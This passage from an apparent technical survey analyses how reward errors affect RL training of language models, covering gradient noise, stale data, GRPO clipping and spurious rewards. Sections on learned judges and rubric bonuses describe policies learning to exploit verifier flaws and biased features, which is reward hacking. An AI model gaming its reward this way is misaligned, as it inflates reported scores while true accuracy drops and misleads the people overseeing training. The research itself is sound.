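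The problem could not be seen in the observed reward, which averaged 149% higher on wrong labels than on clean ones. The wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give, so in terms of the growth condition, they started with a high frequency. With several attempts per question, the trained model was also up to 6.1 points less likely than the untrained one to find a right answer.

When Zhu and Kang used random integers as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This result is harder to explain, because a policy should seldom match such labels and one might therefore expect little change. One possible reason is that GRPO magnifies rare rewards. If one guess in a group of 16 happens to match, its advantage is +3.87.

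Ordinary human mistakes in training data also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

In Zhang's MBPP experiment, described earlier, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward but barely affected held-out accuracy. Over five pairs of runs, the upper confidence limit on the accuracy loss was 0.75 points. Zhu and Kang's results might lead one to expect a destructive effect, because incomplete tests accept the same wrong program every time. Part of the apparent inflation came from faults in the extended tests and similar artifacts. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extended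 tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong.

The share of false positives among accepted programs also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. In about 12% of groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the whole positive advantage went to programs that failed the extended tests. Even so, 800-step runs with two other small models showed no growth in the false-positive share, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

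Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. Samples from the untrained models already contained most of the characteristic wrong outputs. Within a group, false positives and correct programs received the same advantage. On the task with the largest persistent false positive, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. These errors may have lacked a common feature that could spread between tasks the way a trigger word does.

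The result applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs. Training raised held-out accuracy on MBPP by less than 3 points with either set of tests, so the faulty rewards had little improvement to prevent. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a sudden drop in test accuracy midway through training after its developers added programming problems with weak tests. That comparison is less controlled than Zhang's, because the added problems came from unfiltered collections and may have differed in other ways.

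### Collapse against learned judges

A policy has more features to exploit when the judge is itself a language model. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a judge fine-tuned to check mathematical answers performed well on a fixed test set, but during reinforcement learning the policy learned to exploit it, and accuracy fell until training collapsed. Training remained stable with the same judge without fine-tuning, and with a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a judge collapsed on MATH. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a policy finds a trigger can depend on chance.

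Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this process by adding biases to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks, using a judge's score plus a bonus for one chosen feature, such as certain words or a certain layout. The policy exploited six of the eight bonuses, starting between steps 68 and 478. In one medical run, its score on the HealthBench benchmark fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

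Features that accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner, since both the accurate part of the reward and the bonus reinforced them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. The slowest feature to spread was a layout that the model produced in only 66% of attempts even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely affected how fast this layout spread once the policy had found it.

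### How to sort an error

These results suggest three questions to ask about a known error before training.

If the policy can't produce the trigger for a reward error, it can't exploit the error, though the error may still waste training data or slow learning. A sample without the trigger is only weak evidence that the policy can't produce it. If none of 1,000 answers contains the trigger, its frequency could still be as high as 0.3%. At that frequency, the 128,000 answers drawn in a 500-step run like those of Egashira and colleagues would include nearly 400 with the trigger.

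The danger from an answer feature that triggers a reward error depends on how often the policy already produces it, compared with how often it answers the same prompt correctly. A trigger that appears in 5% of answers poses little threat on prompts where the policy is right half the time, but it could come to dominate the policy's answers where the policy is right only 1% of the time. Averaging over all prompts can hide this danger.

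A feature's reward gain is the verifier's average reward for answers with the feature minus its average reward for answers without it, measured on the same prompts. A feature that only sometimes triggers acceptance loses its advantage as the policy improves, while one that always does keeps some advantage until the verifier accepts nearly all other answers. The true accuracy of answers with the feature then indicates whether to expect true performance to plateau or collapse.

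Gupta and Joshi point out that there is still no theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors. The three questions can help a developer decide which errors to fix first, but without such a theory they don't give a threshold below which an error is safe.

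## Checking whether the sampled gradient shows the right direction

The tests so far concern the expected gradient, which averages over every answer the policy might give. A real update uses one batch of sampled answers, and its direction can be far from the average. Many optimizers also rescale the gradient, so a noisy batch can move the parameters as far as a clean one. Suppose every step has the same length $\alpha$. Then the true reward rises on average by at least

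$$\alpha \, \|\nabla V\| \; \mathbb{E}[\cos] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\alpha^2$$

as Osband showed in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). Here $\cos$ is the cosine between the sampled gradient and the true one, and $\beta$ is the bound on curvature from before. For short steps, progress therefore depends on the average cosine within a batch, which can be close to zero even when the expected gradient is exactly right.

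### How much noise reward errors add

Take the additive noise from before, with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ for every answer, and a fresh draw each time. For a batch of $B$ independent answers, the sampled gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} (A_i + \varepsilon_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Since the noise is independent of the answers, the cross terms average to zero, and the covariance splits into two parts:

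$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Big( \mathrm{Cov}\big(A\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big) + \sigma^2 F \Big)$$

The covariance of the sampled gradient has two parts. The first comes from sampling and exists even with perfect rewards. The second comes from reward noise and equals $\sigma^2 F/B$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $F$ is the Fisher matrix and $B$ is the batch size. The error that reward noise adds to the gradient therefore has an average squared length of $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/B$. If each action has its own logit, $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is one minus the sum of the squared action probabilities.

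For the policy that gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where only the third is correct, the trace is 0.54 and the true gradient has a length of 0.11. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error it adds to the gradient from a batch of 11 answers is typically about as long as the true gradient. Reducing that error to a tenth of the true gradient's length requires a batch a hundred times larger.

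Flipped verdicts add noise and shrink the signal as well. If a verifier gets each verdict wrong with probability $\rho$, the variance around an answer's average reward is $\rho(1-\rho)$, and the expected gradient is $1-2\rho$ times its clean length. The batch size needed to hold this noise at a given fraction of the signal is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{(1-2\rho)^2}$$

This is 0.14 for an error rate of 10%, 0.75 for 25% and 6 for 40%. The batch must therefore be about 43 times as large at 40% as at 10%, even though the expected direction is exactly right at both rates.

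*SPEED-RL* (2025), a method for choosing training prompts, judges how informative a prompt is by the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is its squared length divided by its variance. When this ratio is close to zero, a single step gives almost no expected improvement. Low ratios are a particular problem for RLVR. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives the ratio for GRPO and for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on labelled answers, and finds it much lower for GRPO at the same batch size.

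### When the right answer is rare

The direction of the sampled gradient is nearly random if the policy seldom gives the right answer, even when the verifier is accurate. Osband shows how few samples carry useful information by analyzing a policy that gives the right answer with probability $p$ and spreads the remaining probability evenly over many wrong answers.

With a constant baseline $b$, each right answer in the batch contributes $1-b$ times its score, which points exactly along the true gradient. Each wrong answer contributes $-b$ times its own score, which has a length of about 1 and a cosine of only about $p$ with the true gradient. Nearly all of the wrong answer's contribution is sideways. Over the batch, the part along the gradient averages about $p$, while the random sideways parts add up to a length of about $b/\sqrt{B}$. As long as the sideways part dominates,

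$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{p\sqrt{B}}{b}$$

Getting a reliable direction takes many more than $b^2/p^2$ samples. For $p = 0.01$ and $b = 0.5$, the noise and the signal have equal length at 2,500 samples, and reaching an average cosine of 0.9 takes about 10,600.

Setting the baseline to $p$, the policy's average reward, cuts each wrong answer's weight from 0.5 to 0.01, which shrinks the sideways noise by a factor of 50. A right answer gets a weight of 0.99, so a single one in a batch of 100 outweighs the combined noise of the other 99 by ten to one. The direction is therefore nearly perfect whenever the batch contains a right answer. The chance that a batch of $B$ samples contains none is $(1-p)^B$. Reducing this chance to $\delta$ takes about $\log(1/\delta)/p$ samples, or 300 for a 95% chance of at least one right answer. The required batch size thus falls from order $1/p^2$ to order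 $1/p$.

The table gives the average cosine for $p = 0.01$ and 99 equally likely wrong answers.

| Batch size | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

GRPO's group average has much the same effect as the better baseline. In 85% of groups of 16, no answer is right and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. If exactly one is right, the direction has a cosine of about 0.97. On such prompts, a developer using group averages mostly loses time, whereas one using a badly chosen constant baseline also takes many steps in arbitrary directions.

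The calculation assumes separate logits and varied mistakes. If every mistake were the same wrong answer, there would be no sideways direction, because making that answer less likely could only help the right one. But the need for about $1/p$ samples doesn't depend on these assumptions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) considers any differentiable policy whose reward is zero except on successes, which have probability $p$. It proves that, without a baseline, one sample's average contribution in any direction is at most $\sqrt{p}$ times its root-mean-square size. Averaging over $B$ samples improves this ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$, so the signal can't clearly exceed the noise until $B$ is well above $1/p$.

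*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured gradient noise directly on two sets of mathematics problems and a maze task. With MaxRL, the training method the paper introduces, a baseline lowered gradient variance at every number of samples per prompt. The reduction was largest with few samples and disappeared with enough of them.

Random false positives undo most of the gain from a good baseline. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, and the baseline is the average observed reward, about 0.11. An accepted wrong answer now has a weight of about 0.89, nearly all of it sideways. The noise from false positives has a variance of about $\rho^+(1-\rho^+)$ per sample, however rare the right answer is, while the signal is $Jp$. For them to have equal length, the batch must contain about

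$$\frac{\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2 p^2}$$

answers. That is about 1,100 for $p = 0.01$ and 110,000 for $p = 0.001$, so the requirement is back to order $1/p^2$. False negatives are much cheaper in this respect. Rejecting half of the right answers only doubles the number of samples needed to find an accepted one. On prompts that the policy rarely solves, a developer who can afford only small batches should therefore worry about false positives first.

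### When the policy is nearly always right

Noise is also a problem late in training. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) shows that the estimator's variance, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, can grow without bound as the policy approaches the best one. With separate logits, if the policy is wrong with probability $\delta$, the true gradient's length is proportional to $\delta$, but the trace of $F$ is about $2\delta$, so the gradient noise caused by reward noise shrinks only with the square root of $\delta$. Suppose there are three answers with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first is correct, and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. It then takes a batch of 17 to reduce the gradient noise to the size of the true gradient. With probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, it takes a batch of 167.

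However, a wrong answer's score now points largely against the true gradient, unlike when the right answer is rare. In the first of these examples, the cosine between the two is −0.86, and it approaches −0.71 for a policy with many equally likely wrong answers. An update that makes a sampled mistake less likely subtracts this score, so it points roughly in the right direction. Rare mistakes still add noise perpendicular to the true gradient because their scores are long, but correctly penalizing them also provides useful signal.

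### Answers from old or faulty copies

The calculations so far assume that the current policy generated the answers. Large training systems often break this assumption to save time. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) cites speedups of two to three times from letting one copy of the model generate answers while another trains, so the answers come from a policy several updates old. Waiting for fresh answers doesn't remove the problem entirely. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

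Stale answers matter for reward errors because the score function averages to zero only over the policy's own answers. Let $\mu$ be the vector of probabilities with which the old copy gives each answer, $p$ the current policy's vector, and $y^*$ the only right answer. With separate logits, random verdict errors and a baseline $b$, the expected update becomes

$$J\,\mu(y^*)\,(e_{y^*} - p) \;+\; (\rho^+ - b)\,(\mu - p)$$

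The first term points along the true gradient. The second depends only on how the current policy differs from the old one. It pulls the current policy back towards the old policy if the baseline is below the false-positive rate, and pushes it further away if the baseline is above that rate.

Suppose the old copy gave three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Only the third answer is right. The verifier accepts every right answer and a random half of the wrong ones. On fresh answers, the alignment would be exactly 1 with any constant baseline. On the old copy's answers with no baseline, it is −0.98, so the update moves probability from the right answer back to the wrong ones. If the baseline is the old answers' average observed reward, 0.55, the alignment is above 0.99. A constant error in the reward or the baseline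 is therefore harmless on fresh data but can reverse the update on stale data.

The standard remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each answer's term by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. This restores the correct expected gradient, so random errors again only multiply it by $J$. The method requires the exact old probabilities and can add a lot of variance. In the example, the three weights are 0.5, 0.67 and 5, and the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative, is only 36% of the batch.

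For long answers the weights can become extreme, because an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token's probability differs by about 5%. Over 1,000 tokens, the variance of the log-ratio is 2.5, and if it is normally distributed, the effective sample size is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8% of the batch. For a batch of 512 answers, that is about 42, and one wrong verdict on a heavily weighted answer can determine the direction of the whole update.

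Training runs do collapse under such conditions. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tracked the effective sample size during reinforcement learning on language models and reported a collapse when the answers were ten steps old, even with the weights capped at 8. It attributed the collapse to high-variance updates dominated by a few answers. In GRPO runs on Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training became unstable when the product of the delay and the learning rate exceeded a roughly constant value. By that rule, a developer who doubles the delay should halve the learning rate. Among the unstable runs, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the delay.

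### Weighting answers by delight

Osband's *Delightful Policy Gradient* (DG) changes which answers shape the update and needs no record of the old probabilities. It defines an answer's *surprisal* as $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$, which is large for unlikely answers, and its *delight* as the advantage times the surprisal. Each term of the policy gradient then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-A\,(-\log \pi_\theta(y))/\eta}}$$

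where the temperature $\eta$ is normally 1. (In a language model, the same formula applies to each token.) An answer with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.91 if its advantage is +0.5, and 0.09 if its advantage is −0.5. Common answers have little surprisal, so their weight stays close to 0.5 either way. DG therefore learns from rare successes and largely ignores rare failures.

For a single prompt with one right answer and equally likely wrong ones, Osband proves that DG leaves the expected direction unchanged and reduces the noise perpendicular to it. With 100 possible answers, a baseline of 0.5 and a policy that is right half the time, the average cosine falls short of 1 by only 4% as much as it does with the plain gradient. The benefit depends on the baseline. If the right answer has a probability of 1% and the baseline equals that probability, wrong answers have an advantage of only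 −0.01. The baseline has then already removed most of the noise from wrong answers, and DG hardly suppresses them further because it gives them a weight of 0.49.

With many prompts, DG also deliberately changes the expected direction. The plain gradient gives most weight to prompts that the policy already solves. With a baseline of zero, a prompt solved 99% of the time gets 9.9 times the weight of one solved 10% of the time. DG reduces this factor to 5.5. In effect, DG maximizes the average of $\log(1+p)$ instead of the average of $p$. This makes it less aligned with the true gradient as defined here, but it could still be better over a whole run, since the harder prompts have more room to improve.

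Osband tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training a small network to identify digits with feedback only on whether each guess was right. DG closed about half the gap between the plain policy gradient and ordinary supervised training. It also did better than training on the exact policy gradient, so less sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

### Tests with stale data and corrupted rewards

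A second paper by Osband (2026), *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (originally titled *Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient*), tests DG on flawed data. In the MNIST task, an old copy of the network made the guesses. With a delay of 1,000 steps, uncorrected policy-gradient training never got below 90% error, which is chance level. Exact importance weights cut the error to about 8% after 10,000 steps, and DG reached 2% without any correction.

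The baseline explains part of this contrast. These runs used the network's true probability of being right as the baseline, which requires labels that a real learner wouldn't have. With a baseline of zero, uncorrected training did about as well as DG and better than importance weighting. This fits the formula for stale answers, whose second term is zero when the rewards are accurate and the baseline is zero. The expected update for each image then points along the true gradient.

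The paper's theory covers a policy that is nearly always right and trains on a mixture of its own answers and answers from another source. In the plain gradient, wrong answers from the other source keep adding sideways noise in proportion to their share of the data. Under DG, this noise fades as the policy becomes less likely to give those answers. The proof assumes accurate rewards, a baseline of 0.5 and separate logits.

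The evidence on reward errors comes from one experiment on *token reversal*, where a transformer with about 100,000 parameters must repeat a sequence of ten binary tokens backwards. The reward is the share of tokens it gets right before its first mistake. Osband replaced 1% of the rewards with coin flips and trained the model for 1,000 steps of 100 sequences each, with 30 random seeds. DG ended with substantially lower error than the plain gradient, PPO and PMPO, which considers only whether an answer was better or worse than average. DG's error stayed low at every corruption rate up to about 1%.

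However, the other methods had high error across the whole range, including at the lowest corruption rates. DG learns this task faster, so its lead at 1% does not measure how well it tolerates wrong rewards. The corruption was also mild and random, and the experiment had no feature that a policy could learn to exploit. Replacing 1% of rewards with coin flips turns an average reward of $r$ into $0.99r + 0.005$, which shortens the expected policy gradient by 1% without changing its direction.

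Other tests on the same task used old copies, mismatched probabilities, and a faulty copy that sometimes output only zeros. DG performed best in each. With several of these problems at once, along with corrupted rewards, DG learned to reverse sequences of about 13 tokens in 10,000 steps, compared with 8 for PMPO and 5 for PPO. These were all small, controlled experiments on a single processor, and none used a language model or a real distributed training system.

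### How delight can mislead

DG assumes that a rare answer with a good reward is a real discovery, but a false positive on a rare answer looks exactly the same. Osband calls this *false delight* and identifies it as the method's main failure mode.

Random errors alone can produce it. Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the baseline is 0.5, and a particular wrong answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In the plain gradient, its score has an average weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, so the many rejections outweigh the few acceptances. DG multiplies the acceptances by 0.99 and the rejections by 0.01, which makes the average weight +0.045. A right answer of the same probability still gets a larger positive weight, about 0.5, so learning doesn't necessarily reverse. DG reduces noise, but the theorem that random errors only rescale the expected gradient no longer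 applies.

The danger is greatest when one answer's reward is much noisier than the others'. Osband compares a machine that always pays \$1 with one that pays \$50 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The second averages only 50 cents a try, but each win combines a large advantage with high surprisal, and the surprisal grows as the policy learns to avoid the machine. In an MNIST experiment, he added noise to the reward only when the network guessed zero. DG beat the plain gradient when the noise had a standard deviation below 1 but failed abruptly near 1, while the plain gradient got worse gradually. When the rewards for every guess were equally noisy, the two methods degraded together. No rule that uses only one reward and one probability at a time can distinguish a newly discovered good answer from a lucky reward, so a developer would have to sample the suspicious answer again or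 check it by other means.

### Escaping a confident mistake

DG has another potential advantage, which doesn't depend on sampling noise. The plain gradient can strengthen a mediocre answer that already has most of the probability. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.94, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.05. The average reward is 0.48, so the mediocre answer's reward is slightly above average.

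| Method | Best answer's logit | Mediocre answer's logit | Bad answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | +0.0052 | +0.0188 | −0.0240 |
| DG | +0.0047 | +0.0004 | −0.0051 |

Under the plain gradient, the mediocre answer's logit rises more than three times as fast as the best one's, mainly because the bad answer lowers the average. DG gives the bad answer little weight, so the best answer gains on the mediocre one from the start.

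For a limiting version of DG that discards every answer with a negative advantage, there is a bound on how long the escape takes. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the total probability of all the answers other than the dominant one, $K$ the number of answers, and $\Delta$ the reward gap between the best answer and the dominant one. The best answer catches up, or the policy leaves the neighborhood of the corner, within a training time of

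$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\epsilon_0}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{dominant}}}{p_{\text{best}}}$$

The bound assumes exact gradients, accurate and distinct rewards, and separate logits. It also assumes that the policy starts close enough to the corner and that the best answer holds at least a $1/K$ share of $\epsilon_0$. The escape time grows only logarithmically with how far behind the best answer is, but in proportion to $1/\epsilon_0$, so escaping a very confident mistake is still slow. At ordinary temperatures, the same mechanism works near the corner because DG's weight on a harmful answer shrinks as the answer becomes rarer.

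Neural networks don't meet these assumptions because their outputs share parameters. In one MNIST test, a network first trained for up to 10,000 steps to give every digit the same wrong label. DG then recovered to about the same error regardless of how long this phase lasted, while the plain gradient did worse after longer phases.

But shared parameters can also make DG fail where the plain gradient succeeds. Suppose an action earns 10 in one situation and loses 100 in another, both situations are equally common, and a single parameter sets the action's probability in both. The best policy never takes the action, and the exact plain gradient leads to that policy. Once the action is rare, DG gives almost no weight to the loss of 100 but nearly full weight to the gain of 10. It settles on taking the action about 12% of the time and loses about 5 per round on average, even though every reward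 is accurate.

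## Checking what the training algorithm adds

Unlike the basic policy-gradient formula, GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, averages over the tokens of an answer, and often takes several steps on the same batch, with clipping to limit how much they change the model. Each of these can change a model's performance, so an improvement or decline during training is not enough to show whether the reward was informative or faulty.

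### How the standard deviation reweights prompts

If errors are random, $J$ is positive and groups are large, each prompt still moves the policy in the right direction. However, GRPO weights each prompt by $J/\tilde\sigma$, which depends on how often the policy answers it correctly. The table compares accurate verdicts with verdicts flipped 10% of the time.

| Success rate | Accurate, large groups | Flipped, large groups | Accurate, groups of 16 | Flipped, groups of 16 |
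|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 7.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

In large groups, accurate rewards give the hard prompt 3.6 times the weight of the easier one, and the flips reduce this to about 1.6 times. The flips make the verifier accept 11.6% of the answers to the hard prompt, most of them wrong, which raises the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.32. The change is smaller in groups of 16 because 72% of the hard prompt's groups contain no right answer and contribute nothing even when the verifier is accurate.

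GRPO therefore doesn't climb the average success rate, even with perfect rewards. Since $1/\sqrt{V(1-V)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{V}$, its expected update in large groups is the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt{V_x}\,\big]$$

By this measure, going from 2% to 4% on one prompt counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 52% on another. Random errors replace $V_x$ with the acceptance rate $\tilde V_x$, and when 10% of rewards are flipped, the factor is only 1.5.

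The weights matter when a change that helps one prompt hurts another. Suppose raising one shared parameter increases the success rate on the 50% prompt at a rate of 0.02 and decreases it on the 2% prompt at a rate of 0.01. The net effect is positive, so the plain policy gradient raises the parameter. GRPO with accurate rewards lowers it, because 2 × 0.02 is less than 7.1 × 0.01. With flipped verdicts, GRPO raises it, because 1.6 × 0.02 is more than 2.5 × 0.01. In this example, errors in the reward happen to improve average accuracy by offsetting the extra weight GRPO gives to hard prompts.

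Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it gives every prompt the same weight, $J$. Gupta and Joshi note that it also drops GRPO's normalization by answer length. Under that normalization, doubling the length of a wrong answer halves the penalty on each token.

### Ratio clipping, step by step

PPO and GRPO usually draw a large batch of answers from the current policy, split it into smaller batches, and update the parameters once for each. The first update uses fresh answers. By the second, the policy has changed, so the algorithm compares each token's new probability with the one it had when the batch was drawn:

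$$u = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

For each token, the algorithm then maximizes

$$\min\big(\,u A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(u,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\,\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual values of $\varepsilon$. The effect on the token depends on the sign of its advantage.

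| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1+\varepsilon$ | No gradient | Token becomes less likely |
| Within the range | Token becomes more likely | Token becomes less likely |
| Below $1-\varepsilon$ | Token becomes more likely | No gradient |

Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favors, the algorithm stops pushing it further that way, but can still push it back.

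Suppose the rewards are random, so positive and negative advantages are equally common. Within the range, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Outside it, clipping removes the push away from the old probability and leaves the one back towards it. Whether this favors likely tokens depends on which end of the range they can reach. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, consider a token with an old probability of 0.85 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push this token up. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the upward and downward effects of clipping roughly balance.

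However, the likely token's probability must fall to 0.68 before clipping affects it, which takes a drop of 0.98 in its log-odds. A rare token reaches its limits much sooner. If the only alternative has a probability of 0.15, it reaches its upper limit, 0.18, when its log-odds rise by 0.22, and its lower limit, 0.12, when they fall by 0.26. Random steps of equal size therefore reach the upper limit slightly more often, and the updates that clipping still allows there make the rare token less likely. Clipping thus biases the update slightly towards what the policy already does, but only after the policy has moved some distance within one batch. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also points out that clipping can be active without causing net bias.

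### Why random rewards should have no average effect

Random rewards directly test what the algorithm adds. If a coin toss decides each reward, independently of the answer, the expected policy gradient is zero because the score function averages to zero. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

GRPO's standardization doesn't change this. The advantages in a group always add up to zero and all have the same distribution, so each has a mean of zero. Since they are also independent of the answers,

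$$\mathbb{E}[\,A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\,] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i)\,] = 0$$

This remains true when an older copy of the policy generated the answers, because the first factor is zero. The argument fails with clipping, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result that also covers clipping. If the rewards are random and no training decision depends on the verifier, replacing the verifier with any other does not change the distribution of training runs. Any gain must then come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm, because the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

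Accuracy can change even when the expected gradient is zero. Suppose a policy has two possible answers and is right 20% of the time. If training moves its log-odds up or down by 1 with equal probability, accuracy becomes either 40.5% or 8.4%, which averages 24.4%. The gain comes from the curvature of the softmax. In this simple model, random steps raise average accuracy when it is below 50% and lower it when it is above. Individual runs can also drift far in either direction, so a single run with random rewards is very weak evidence.

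### Large gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on math problems, varying only the rule for assigning rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
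| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers gave similar gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, while rewarding none had no effect. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, although OLMo improved with correct ones.

Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to what they call *code reasoning*. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and made up the output, since it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of code answers to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for both kinds of answer, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points, or roughly half of the gain.

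Two interventions support the link. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised the untrained model's accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Rewarding boxed answers no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B when combined with a ban on Python. Training with incorrect labels still improved MATH-500 accuracy under the same ban, so code reasoning can't be the only habit involved. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, however, code reasoning ruined accuracy.

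This explains how a change in habits can raise accuracy, but not why random rewards should strengthen a good habit more often than weaken it. Curvature alone would tend to reduce a habit already present in 65% of answers.

### Testing the clipping explanation

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies habits that are already common. They tested this by removing clipping in three ways: deleting it from the code, making each small batch as large as the whole batch, and drawing fewer answers at a time. With the last two methods, the algorithm updates only once per batch, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. Random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but gave no robust improvement over 650 steps when it was removed by any of the three methods. A programming error is unlikely because the three methods agree, but unclipped runs varied widely with the random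 seed, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test with the same model, training data and main settings and found the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also proved that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that the correction is too weak to guide learning.

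The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only sizes, not signs. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A clipping correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to the number of steps and match that total after about 300 steps. The unclipped runs are better evidence because they show that accuracy can rise without clipping bias.

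Chen and colleagues found that clipping changes how varied the answers are. With random rewards, Qwen's answers became more uniform with clipping and more varied without it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 as its gradients exploded.

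Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the whole algorithm instead, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards using RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLOO is the plain policy gradient with the average reward of the other answers in the group as its baseline, and REBEL approximates the natural gradient. With both of these methods, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose under correct ones. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another.

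A more consistent bias appeared in a problem with two choices that were equally good on average. GRPO came to favor whichever choice was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not. Memorized answers and reasoning habits can't explain this result, and the direction of the bias is consistent with the clipping argument. The language-model experiment holds the model and the rewards fixed but changes several parts of the algorithm at once. Oertell and colleagues blame heuristics such as clipping and normalization. Standardizing the advantages can't bias the expected update when rewards are random, but it changes the size of the steps and therefore how far a run drifts.

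The evidence supports a clipping bias in simple problems but does not establish that this bias causes the large gains in language models. Shao and colleagues kept that explanation in their 2026 revision. They and Chen and colleagues used different training software and possibly different prompts in their experiments, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt. An experiment that varied only clipping, with the same software and prompt, and averaged over many seeds could settle the disagreement.

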